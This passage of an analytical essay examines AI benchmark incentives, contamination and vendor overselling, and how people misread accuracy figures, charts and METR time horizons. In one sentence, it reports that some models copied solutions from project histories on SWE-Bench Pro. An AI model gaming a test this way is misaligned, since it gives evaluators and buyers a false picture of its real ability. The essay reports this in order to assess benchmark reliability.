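Esposito and Zhang do provide evidence that experts are scarce. Their data come from micro1, which recruits professionals to help train and evaluate AI systems, and cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. After adjustment for profession, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

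The company that supplied these figures sells expert labour, so it benefits from the conclusion that experts are rare and valuable. The data also cover training and evaluation work in general, not only the writing of benchmark questions. They show that harder work pays better, which supports part of the argument, but they do not show that the cost of a good question rises ever faster as models improve.

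### A simulated market for AI models

Researchers cannot observe a model's true ability or rerun the AI market under different rules. Dave and colleagues therefore simulated the market, with six developers, a test maker, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers. Each simulation ran for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. The developers, investors and regulator were controlled by language models in some runs and followed simple rules in others. Customers always followed rules.

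Each simulated AI model had abilities in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score was a weighted average of these abilities plus some random error. Developers did not know the exact weights, but they could estimate them from their models' scores and choose which abilities to improve. Customers chose a model partly by its published scores, but their satisfaction depended on how well its abilities matched their needs.

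Developers that follow benchmark scores can disappoint their customers. As a simplified example, suppose a benchmark weights reasoning at 80% and communication at 20%, while customers weight them at 30% and 70%. Improving a model's reasoning by ten points would raise its score by eight points and customer satisfaction by three. The same improvement in communication would raise the score by two points and satisfaction by seven. A developer that wants the higher score will therefore improve reasoning, even though customers would prefer better communication.

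Something similar happened in the simulation. Its 13 benchmarks together gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did, and developers improved most in the areas that raised their scores. By the end, customers received less than some benchmarks indicated and more than others indicated. However, Dave and colleagues built the mismatch between benchmarks and customers into the simulation, so it can show what would follow from such a mismatch but not whether real benchmarks have one.

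They also compared public benchmarks with private ones, which keep their questions and weights secret. In runs where language models made the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three, a clinical reasoning test, mainly measured knowledge. The private version gave more credit for general reasoning, which developers had already improved because other benchmarks rewarded it. As a result, scores rose but customers were no better off.

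This result depends on assuming that private tests weight abilities differently from public ones. The pattern disappeared when the weights were identical. In the rule-based runs, the different weights directly accounted for at least 93% of the change, and secrecy had little detectable effect on what developers built. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that secret tests change developers' behaviour, but it suggests that a secret test can still reward the wrong ability.

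Conflicts of interest were tested in only two runs, both with language models. Developers in these runs could pay to submit several versions of a model and count the best result. The gap between score and satisfaction widened slightly in both, but two runs are too few to establish an effect.

Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, not predictions about real markets. They assigned customers' needs partly by judgement. When they measured satisfaction only for customers who cared most about safety, the results for four of the 13 benchmarks reversed. The simulation also left out competition between test makers, and customers who run private tests or use several models at once. Andreessen Horowitz found that real companies often do both, so the simulation may exaggerate how much scores control the market.

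### What keeps scores honest

A developer that exaggerates a model's performance may lose the customer when that customer next chooses one. In the 2026 survey, 81% of companies were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% under a year earlier. These companies can give the same task to rival products and compare the results, which makes it harder for developers to hide poor performance behind a published score.

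Switching to another supplier's model is becoming harder. Companies write long instructions for agents that carry out many steps, and may have to revise and retest those instructions for a different model. One executive told Wang and colleagues that switching models could now take a lot of engineering time. A developer that wins a customer with an inflated score may therefore keep that customer if its model is only slightly worse than the alternatives.

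Independent testers can correct some scores before a purchase. The Center for AI Safety, which published *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, tests all models with the same setup, so no developer gains from a special harness. But a common setup doesn't fix faulty questions, and about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro later turned out to be broken.

The testing company Artificial Analysis stopped using SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June 2026, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company replaced it with DeepSWE. On the company's combined coding index, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 came first with 77. Replacing a bad test was reasonable, but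 the change also shows how much a tester's choice of benchmarks can affect the ranking.

Independent testers need money too, and donors can pay for work that the market would not. Epoch AI lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, such a donor pays for benefits that the test maker could not turn into income. Epoch also runs SWE-bench Verified and labels it "Flawed", a warning that a company selling the test would have less reason to publish.

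Developers sometimes criticise tests they once promoted. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, first with SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, and then with SWE-Bench Pro. It published evidence that its own GPT-5.2 had been exposed to some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified, which a company that cared only about marketing would probably not have done. OpenAI also uses benchmark results to help decide whether its models are safe to release, so it needs some scores to be accurate even if inflated ones would help sales.

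The timing of both decisions also suited OpenAI. In February, The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated test can make rivals look better. The second withdrawal came on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day. Willison (2026) points out in *GPT-5.6* that the new model scored 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80%. He thinks this may help explain the timing of OpenAI's criticism.

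OpenAI's criticism was largely correct, whatever its motive. When the SWE-Bench Pro team later repaired its benchmark, it changed or removed more tasks than OpenAI had called broken. An Anthropic model came first on the repaired version, so the faults do not account for Anthropic's strong results on the test.

Competitors are useful checkers even when they act out of self-interest, because they have the skill to find a benchmark's faults and a reason to publish them. This works best when one of them has scored badly. Large developers have less reason to audit a test on which they all do well.

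### The case that companies oversell on purpose

Branford and Kraft argue that companies have not only weak incentives for accuracy but also economic and political reasons to oversell benchmark results. High scores make models appear increasingly human-like, which helps to sell them. The scores can also make AI seem too complicated for outsiders, which discourages policymakers, journalists and users from trying to shape it.

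There is direct evidence of deliberate exaggeration in the case of Meta's Llama 4. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion because he was a senior insider, but it covers only one launch.

They also cite FrontierMath and the finding by Bean and colleagues that about half of benchmark articles offer no evidence that the test measures what it claims to. OpenAI and the maker of FrontierMath kept an important relationship secret, but that does not show that OpenAI's score was false. The weaknesses in many published benchmarks could result from haste or lack of money as easily as from a wish to mislead.

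Branford and Kraft accept that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove. They offer less evidence for the political motive than for the economic one, and omit a detailed account of the industry's lobbying for lack of space. They also write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders. This is an overstatement, because companies use benchmarks to narrow their choices, and models with higher scores across many tests have also become better at real work.

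Their argument is more convincing where it does not depend on bad intentions. They describe a system in which each decision is defensible but the combined effect is harmful. A developer reports its best result because its rivals do, a test maker accepts money because good questions are expensive, and a journalist prints the ranking because readers want one. As competitive models become more expensive to build, a few wealthy companies receive a growing share of the rewards for high scores.

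If the incentives are the main problem, punishing a few dishonest companies will not solve it. Esposito and Zhang propose publicly funded institutes that are independent of AI developers. These institutes would keep current questions secret to prevent contamination, but publish who governs each test, how they choose the experts, how the experts produce the questions and when old questions are due for replacement. FrontierMath began with almost the opposite arrangement, in which one developer had access to most of the answers and the public was not told who funded the test.

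## How non-specialists read accuracy figures and percentage gains

A single score suits developers and journalists because readers can take it in quickly, but people easily misread percentages at a glance. A seller can describe the same improvement in several correct ways that leave very different impressions. Many people also misjudge what a stated accuracy means for the next answer they get. Researchers have tested how people read such figures in studies of AI systems, medical statistics and charts.

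### One gain, three percentages

If a model's score rises from 80% to 90%, it has gained ten percentage points. This is a relative gain of 12.5%, because the model now completes 90 tasks for every 80 it completed before. Its error rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, so it makes half as many mistakes. A rise from 98% to 99% also halves the errors, though it is a gain of only one percentage point, or about 1% in relative terms.

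| Change in score | Percentage points | Relative gain | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 25.2% | 23.2 | 1,160% | 24% |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 5.6% | 50% |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.0% | 50% |

The top row shows o3's launch result on FrontierMath, which a seller could truthfully call a twelvefold improvement or a 24% reduction in failures. Relative gains tend to look largest when the earlier score was low, and error reductions when it was already high, so a company that can choose between them will usually find a large number to report.

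When every mistake takes the same time to correct, the gain in percentage points is the most useful figure. Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices to process, and each mistake takes six minutes to correct. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% saves 100 corrections, or ten hours of work. A rise from 98% to 99% also halves the errors, but it saves only ten corrections, or one hour.

Gains near the top of the scale can also take a lot of work. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) describes a system that identifies which household appliances are using electricity. Raising its accuracy from 85–90% to 94% took several years and significant hardware changes. The gain was four to nine percentage points, but it removed 40% to 60% of the errors.

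The phrase "20% more accurate" is ambiguous. If the old model scored 70%, the new one could score 90% (20 points more), 84% (20% more correct answers) or 76% (20% fewer errors). At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI said the model's answers with web search were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. That could mean a fall from 20 faulty answers in 100 to 11, or from 2 to 1.1. OpenAI published the underlying rates in its technical documentation, but readers could not work them out from the headline claim.

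Some benchmark scores are points on a scale with an arbitrary zero, rather than percentages, so percentage gains in them are meaningless. The latest record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, up from 169 to 174, looks like a 3% improvement, but Epoch could have chosen a zero point that made the same rise look like 30%. It is better to compare the rise with the index's usual pace, at which five points takes about four months.

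Research papers have this problem too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected improvements that papers had claimed on benchmarks graded by a language model. These benchmarks use different scales, so a gain of 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10 is only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 5. When 60 of the claims were converted to the 0-to-5 scale, the median gain was 0.28 points, about the size of the measurement error.

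### When 99% accuracy produces mostly false alarms

Accuracy figures for detectors are especially easy to misread, because the usefulness of an alarm depends on how rare the event is. Suppose a care home uses an AI system to detect falls in video clips. Of 10,000 clips, ten show a fall, and the system is right 99% of the time on both kinds of clip. It would flag about 110 clips, and only about ten of those would show a fall.

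The system will detect about 9.9 of the ten falls and raise a false alarm on 1% of the other 9,990 clips, or about 99.9 clips. Only about 9% of the roughly 110 alarms are therefore real (9.9 / 109.8). A manager who had read "99% accurate" would probably have expected nearly all of them to be real.

The share of clips that show a fall is called the base rate, and it affects how many of a fall detector's alarms are real. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time, both on clips that show a fall and on clips that don't. If 1,000 of 10,000 clips show a fall, 92% of its alarms are real. If only ten do, about 9% are real. With ten falls and a detector that is right 99.9% of the time, half the alarms would be real. Most readers would ignore an improvement of less than one point, but here it makes each alarm more than five times as likely to be real.

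A useless product can score higher on overall accuracy than a useful one. If 10 of 10,000 clips show a fall, a detector that never raises an alarm is right on the other 9,990, or 99.9%, but misses every fall. Buyers also need to know the system's recall, the share of falls it catches, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are real.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. If a nurse needs ten seconds to look at a clip, checking 110 alarms takes about 18 minutes, while watching all 10,000 clips would take almost 28 hours. The harm comes from acting on every alarm as if it were 99% certain, for example by calling an ambulance each time.

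Trained people misread accuracy figures too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported in 2007 that they had asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. In the example, 1% of the women have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy women. About one in ten women with a positive result therefore has cancer. Only 21% of the doctors chose this answer from the four options, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from guessing.

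After a training session taught them to replace the percentages with counts of people, 87% got it right. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and nine of those test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy women. These counts make it much easier to see that most positive results are false.

### Explaining the errors to the public

Machine-learning specialists usually report these results in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a system was right or wrong about each kind of case. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested whether non-specialists can read one. Their example was an algorithm that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

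All seven interviewees, and 98% of the 102 survey respondents, had trouble with terms such as "false positive". "Positive" could mean either that the algorithm had labelled someone high risk or that the person had reoffended. One participant asked, "Can you dumb it down for us regular folks?" The 98% measures reported difficulty rather than wrong answers, so some of those respondents may still have answered correctly.

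More than half of those surveyed (54%) were also confused about which direction to read the table in. For example, one test question asked what percentage of the people who did not reoffend had been labelled high risk, and another asked what percentage of the people labelled high risk did not reoffend. The wording is similar, but the answers can be as far apart as the 1% and 91% in the fall-detector example.

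Shen and colleagues compared the standard table with four other designs in an experiment with 483 people. Plain labels such as "labelled high risk" and "reoffended" significantly improved understanding. The most helpful diagram was a flow chart that showed the direction in which to read it. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the presentation, which a company could fix at little cost.

People respond sensibly to accuracy when they get it in a usable form. Kay and colleagues asked 50 people to judge imaginary products and described accuracy in counts, such as the system recognising a dryer eight times out of ten. When a combined measure of precision and recall rose by one point, the odds that someone found a product acceptable typically rose by about 20%.

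Participants also considered the consequences of mistakes, whereas a single accuracy figure counts false alarms and misses equally. If an imaginary home alarm that recognised strangers texted the owner, people cared more about missed intruders than about false alarms. If it called the police, they cared about both roughly equally. In a second study, of 22 people who used weather forecasts, 88% thought that unexpected rain was worse than forecast rain that never came.

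### How a stated accuracy changes trust

Several experiments have tested whether people follow an AI system more often after reading how accurate it is. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. Participants without help were right 51.1% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing.

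People's accuracy rose to 61.9% when they saw an AI system's predictions, and to 74.6% when the screen also stated the system's true accuracy, 87%. Stating the accuracy helped because people who trusted the system more made better decisions. They would have done better still by always following it.

Lai and Tan then gave other groups false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% and 50% for the same predictions. Trust fell only slightly as the figure fell. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing at random whether a review is genuine or fake, yet people who saw that figure still followed the system more often than people who saw no figure.

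The effect nearly disappeared when the screen added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". People then followed the system about 10% less often than with the percentage alone, and about as often as people who had seen no figure. The added wording may remind readers of the five wrong answers, whereas "an accuracy of approximately 50%" sounds like a technical endorsement. In the same study, highlighting random words in the review also raised trust, which suggests that even uninformative detail can make a system look more credible.

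*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), a larger study, found that people do distinguish between high and low figures. In the study, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made their own prediction, saw the model's and could then change their minds. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, while others had no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

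People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. But figures of 60% and 70% had about the same effect as no figure, contrary to what Lai and Tan had found. There was little sign that people treated 95% differently from 90%, although a model with 95% accuracy makes half as many mistakes. Offering people ten cents for each correct prediction did not change the results.

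The model's stated accuracy explained only about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to its answer. That fell to 1.4% after participants learned, halfway through, that the model had been right on 80% of the tasks so far. In two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues varied this observed accuracy between 55% and 100%. Observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the figure people had first read. After people had seen the model get only 55% right, having first read 60% rather than 90% no longer made a significant difference, but having read 50% rather than 90% still did.

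Trusting a system more does not always lead to better decisions. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000. People working alone were right 78.0% of the time. Accuracy was 79.0% with suggestions from an AI system, and 79.6% when people were also told that the system was right 80% of the time. Neither improvement was statistically significant, although telling people the system's accuracy did make them follow it more.

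Users can learn from an overall accuracy figure how often a system is wrong, but not when. Other participants saw how confident the system was in each suggestion, and they were right 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than the system itself. But the extra information also made them more likely to follow the system when it was confident and wrong. A product that flags its doubtful answers may be worth more to a buyer than one with a slightly higher score.

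*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that readers can discount a bad number. Participants read transcripts of an old American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and had to identify the one telling the truth. They could then switch to an AI adviser's guess. The advisers were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

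In a lie-detection study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, participants who didn't know how accurate the worst AI adviser was trusted it too much and gave fewer right answers than they had alone. Once they knew its accuracy, they relied on it less and the loss disappeared. Knowing the best adviser's accuracy made no difference. The researchers attribute the excessive trust to participants' assumption that the AI was better at detecting lies than it was.

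| Experiment | Accuracy that people read | Effect on following the AI, compared with no figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | 50% to 87% | More often |
| Yin and colleagues | 60% or 70% | About the same |
| Yin and colleagues | 90% or 95% | More often |
| Behzad and colleagues | 80% | More often |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 20% or 40% | Less often |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 60% | About the same |

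Most of these results make sense if people start with their own estimate of the AI's accuracy and revise it when they read a figure. Their trust rises if the figure is above their estimate and falls if it is below. The result for 50% in Lai and Tan's study fits less well, unless the participants expected very little from a machine that judges hotel reviews. Another possibility is that 20% looks bad to anyone, while readers can recognise 50% as bad only if they work out how accurate random guessing would be.

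A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would score. On a test with four answer options, guessing scores 25%, so a model that scores 50% could be one that can answer only a third of the questions and guesses the rest. On an open-ended test such as OSWorld, guessing scores almost nothing, so 50% is a much stronger result.

Online workers in these experiments received free advice from simple systems that each did one narrow task, rather than choosing or paying for a chatbot. Yin and colleagues mention a study by Kennedy and colleagues that came closer to a purchase because people chose between pairs of imaginary models for predicting reoffending. Stated accuracy was among the properties that influenced them most, along with the amount of training data and who had made the algorithm.

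### Why relative gains are more persuasive

None of these experiments showed people an improvement from one model to the next, which is what launch announcements usually advertise. For decades, medical researchers have studied how people read improvements, because a new drug's benefit can also be stated in several ways. A drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack from 2% to 1% halves the risk but helps only one patient in 100. Likewise, a model whose accuracy rises from 98% to 99% makes half as many errors but answers only one more question in 100 correctly.

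In 1993 David Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two imaginary drugs that were equally effective. One drug's description gave the relative reduction in risk, and the other's gave the absolute reduction. Of the patients, 56.8% chose the first drug and only 14.7% chose the second.

A 2011 Cochrane review by Elie Akl and colleagues combined 35 studies of different ways to present health statistics. Patients and health professionals rated a benefit as about 0.4 standard deviations larger, and about 0.7 more persuasive, when they read the relative figure instead of the absolute one. They understood the two formats about equally well, so being able to interpret a relative figure may not protect someone from being impressed by it.

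The effect found in these studies probably runs in the same direction in AI advertising, because the comparison uses the same arithmetic. "Half as many errors" would probably impress readers more than "one percentage point better". But the size of the effect could be quite different, because patients are thinking about a risk to their own health, whereas someone reading a launch post may not know what the benchmark tests and may ignore the number.

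Reporting counts, the remedy from medicine, will probably help with AI too, since Lai and Tan found that counts helped people judge an AI system. For example, a company could write "wrong on 10 of every 1,000 invoices, down from 20", which shows that errors have halved and that they were already rare.

### Bar charts that do not start at zero

A chart can exaggerate a small gain through its vertical axis alone. The first and seventh models on the common-harness list for SWE-bench Verified score 76.8% and 72.8%. If the axis starts at zero, the seventh model's bar is 95% as tall as the first's. If it starts at 70%, the first model's bar is almost two and a half times as tall as the seventh's.

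In five experiments published in 2021 as *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, Brenda Yang and colleagues tested how people read bar graphs whose axis does not start at zero. Overall, 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger on these graphs than on graphs that started at zero. The effect persisted after the researchers explained it to them, and people who were better at reading graphs were no less affected.

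Yang and colleagues also tested doctoral students. Students in both the humanities and quantitative subjects judged the differences to be larger, though the quantitative students were slightly more resistant when they had received no warning. The charts in these studies did not show AI scores, but people were judging the heights of bars, and there is little reason to think a benchmark's name above the chart would change how they judged them.

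An axis that starts at zero can also mislead, by making differences look too small. Bars for 98% and 99% look almost identical, although one model makes twice as many mistakes. In a 2020 study, Michael Correll, Enrico Bertini and Steven Franconeri found that shortened axes made changes look more severe in both line charts and bar charts. They concluded that no single rule suits all data, because the right axis depends on how large a difference matters in practice. For scores near the maximum, charting error rates solves the problem, because the axis can start at zero and the bar for 2% is still twice as tall as the bar for 1%.

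### A chart measured in hours

One of the best-known charts of AI progress uses minutes and hours instead of percentages. Since March 2025, METR has plotted models by their time horizon. METR expects a model with a two-hour time horizon to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

To estimate the horizon, METR first times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer:

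success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β (beta) determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, which is where the 50% comes from. METR uses 50% because it can estimate that point most reliably. To measure a 99% success rate, it would need many more tasks and almost no faulty ones.

The hours in METR's time horizon measure how long a person would need for a task, which the model may finish in minutes. Many people instead take the horizon to be how long a model can work by itself, a reading METR has warned against. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do any job of that length. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed were mostly new to the code, so someone who knows it well could be several times faster.

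The 50% rule is easy to miss, but it greatly affects the result. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. Its first estimates for two models from November 2025 were as follows.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Claude was far ahead on the 50% horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its tasks were 78% longer, but it was slightly behind on the 80% horizon. Both differences were within METR's wide margins of error, but a reader who saw only the main chart would have missed the 80% comparison. A company that needs reliable results should give that comparison more weight.

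The curve also shows that a time horizon is not a sharp limit. With h at 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, β is about 0.58, so Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Readers who take "4 hours 49 minutes" as a guarantee will be disappointed when the model fails at short tasks, and those who take it as a maximum will underestimate the model. Newer models have much longer horizons, but readers can make the same two mistakes with any of them.

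The vertical axis can also confuse readers. METR usually draws it so that each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor, which makes steady doubling look like a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the same data form a curve that stays almost flat for years and then rises steeply. Both charts are accurate, but readers who see only one may think that progress is steady or that it has suddenly sped up, depending on the chart.

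### Whether sellers rely on the confusion

These studies give good evidence that many readers misjudge percentages, alarms and charts, but they don't show that AI companies plan their marketing around such mistakes. Evidence of a plan could be an internal test in which a company compared two wordings and chose the more misleading one, or a pattern of switching between percentage points, relative gains and error reductions to report the largest number each time.

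Without relying on evidence of this kind, Branford and Kraft say it is "plausible and necessary to assume" a motive, because the people who profit most from claims of human-like ability also claim to know the research best. That is a real conflict of interest, but a company with a reason to mislead may not do so.

Launch pages provide some evidence that developers do not set out to mislead readers. Developers report most results as plain percentages in a table, which makes gains near the maximum sound much less impressive than "half as many errors" would. The errors in the GPT-5 launch charts also did not all favour OpenAI.

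A seller can benefit from a misunderstanding without intending to. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an American emergency call centre that had bought a text-message translation system advertised as supporting 55 languages. The supplier had given the staff no evaluation data. When two native speakers tried the system, it handled Arabic only in its formal written form, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in its traditional script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters.

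"55 languages" is a simple count, but a reader can easily take it to mean the system works equally well in all 55. Court and colleagues make the same point about benchmark scores. Professionals learn from experience what translation quality a score represents, while a beginner may assume that a high score means no dangerous errors remain. Their point comes from observation in one city, not an experiment. They accuse no one of bad faith, and note that the people who sell such software do not necessarily understand how it works.

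Some test makers know about the problem and have tried to reduce it. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, which runs benchmarks, lists risks for its safety test. One is that users cannot connect the scores with how a system is likely to behave in the real world. The proposed remedies include showing how people and random guessing would score, and telling the public that the benchmark is not a tool for consumers. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a results website with a simple "AI Nutrition Label" for each model and more detailed pages for experts. Such efforts make it harder for the industry to claim it does not know that readers misunderstand scores, but they do not show that it wants them to.

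The experiments suggest that sellers can gain from leaving readers to guess how well a product works, even if they say nothing false and know no psychology. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people overrated a poor AI adviser until they learned its accuracy, so the seller of a weak product may do best to publish no figure. Yin and colleagues found that a figure of 90% or more increased trust, which gives the seller of a high-scoring product an incentive to publish the score even if the test has little to do with the customer's work.

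Results for trained readers also weaken the claim that marketing depends on untrained ones. Gynaecologists misread test results, health professionals found relative figures more persuasive, and doctoral students in quantitative subjects overestimated differences in charts with truncated axes. Training helped in some of these cases, sometimes a great deal, but an advertisement that also impresses experts does not need an untrained audience. Many of the largest gains in AI would impress even a reader who understood them perfectly. For example, a rise from 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld is large whether measured in percentage points, as a relative gain or by the drop in errors.

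## Whether using a product corrects the first impression

Customers misled by a chatbot's benchmark scores may not soon find out how good it is by using it. A chatbot is harder to judge than an umbrella, whose leaks are obvious, because a wrong answer can read as well as a right one, and few users run a second model alongside for comparison. Even the experienced developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI had sped them up.

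### Chatbots with the wrong description

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether people correct the impression left by a false description once they have used the product. They recruited 162 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person worked with one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5, or one of three generations of Anthropic's Claude.

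Participants first saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of related models. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the models' ranks on LM Arena, so the page resembled what a customer might see at a launch. A third of the participants saw the page for the model they were about to use, a third saw the page for a worse model, and a third saw the page for a better model, so that someone might read about GPT-5 and then talk to GPT-3.5.

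The participants then rated the model before they had typed a word.

| What the page did | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated the model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Described it correctly | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated it | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from the pages that understated the model. Compared with a correct description, understating the model lowered its rating by 0.54 points, while overstating it raised the rating by only 0.13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies have no reason to understate the model they are launching, but their launch tables do make rivals and older models look weak. The result suggests that these comparisons may influence readers more than praise for the new model does.

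The participants then did three tasks with their model, spending at least five minutes on each. They tried to recreate a picture with an image generator, wrote a message to an employer, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Afterwards, people who had read an overstated description lowered their ratings and people who had read an understated one raised them, and the changes were larger when the description was less accurate.

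The gap narrowed, but the people with the overstated descriptions still gave higher ratings. Because of the study's design, they had also used weaker models on average. If experience had fully corrected their first impression, and they could tell a weak model from a strong one, they should have given lower ratings.

It is unclear how much of the gap remained, because Morabito and colleagues chart the average changes but do not give each group's final rating. They also do not test whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. If the final ratings varied between people as much as the first ones did, chance could explain any gap in perceived intelligence smaller than about 0.38 points. The original gap was 0.67 points, so with groups of this size, a gap half as large would be hard to distinguish from no gap.

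### Good work and good opinions

People produced better work when the model they actually used was better, and the description of the model made no detectable difference. But the quality of their work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions improved among people who felt the model had met their expectations, and among those who had become more confident in working with it.

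The first link is unsurprising, since someone who says a model exceeded expectations is almost saying that their opinion of it rose. The link with confidence is more informative because that question was about the participants themselves. It suggests that a product can improve people's opinion of it by making them feel capable, even if their work is no better.

The descriptions also changed how people worked, at least on the task with the funny phrases. People who expected a strong model sent more messages, while those who expected a weak one wrote longer messages and built on its replies more often. The phrases the first group submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording, so a flattering description may lead people to contribute less.

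The descriptions influenced frequent chatbot users about as much as occasional ones, and people who were comfortable with AI about as much as people who were not. This counts against the idea that only newcomers fall for marketing. However, the sample of 162 people was too small to rule out a moderate difference between these groups, and frequent users don't necessarily know how to interpret a score.

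### How far the experiment reaches

All six models are now old (the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025), and the differences between current models may be easier or harder to notice. The participants also formed their opinions in one short session, whereas a customer who uses a product for months has more chances to find its faults. The participants had not paid for the model, and if it did badly they had little to lose beyond the chance of a $10 bonus for the best entry in each task.

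GPT-5 graded most of the work. On a sample, its grades correlated at only 0.30 with the average of three human raters, about the same as the raters' agreement with one another. Grades this noisy make any link between quality and opinion hard to detect, so the link may be real but too weak for this study to find.

Morabito and colleagues did not adjust their p-values for the number of tests they ran. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The researchers made six comparisons between groups before participants used the product. Under a strict correction for six tests, the gap in perceived intelligence between the overstated and understated groups remains significant (p = 0.0009), but the gap in usefulness does not (p = 0.029).

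The researchers conclude that users' ratings reflect expectations at least as much as the model itself. However, they do not report the comparison needed to show this, which is how much the description and the actual model each contributed to the final ratings. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that a first impression can persist after someone has used the model for a session.

### Earlier experiments with AI that did not exist

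A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested for a similar effect with imaginary AI. They gave 369 people word puzzles and told two thirds of them that an AI system was adjusting the difficulty to suit them. There was no such system, but these people expected to do better. In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed help, and afterwards they still believed they had done better with it, although their error rates were no different.

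Believing that an AI is helping can sometimes change people's results too. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people responded faster and performed better when they thought an AI was helping them, even when told it would work badly.

A product rating can have a similar effect. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in the UK to choose between two models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini. When the stars were the only difference shown, 95% chose the five-star model. Among participants who also saw an energy label favouring the three-star model, 39% chose that model. After using it, they gave a median satisfaction rating of 5.33, against 6.00 from people in the same group who had chosen the five-star model.

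The difference in satisfaction is weaker evidence than the difference in choice, because the participants chose their own groups. People who care about energy use may also be harder to please with AI. But the 95% shows how strongly a simple score can influence buyers who have little other information.

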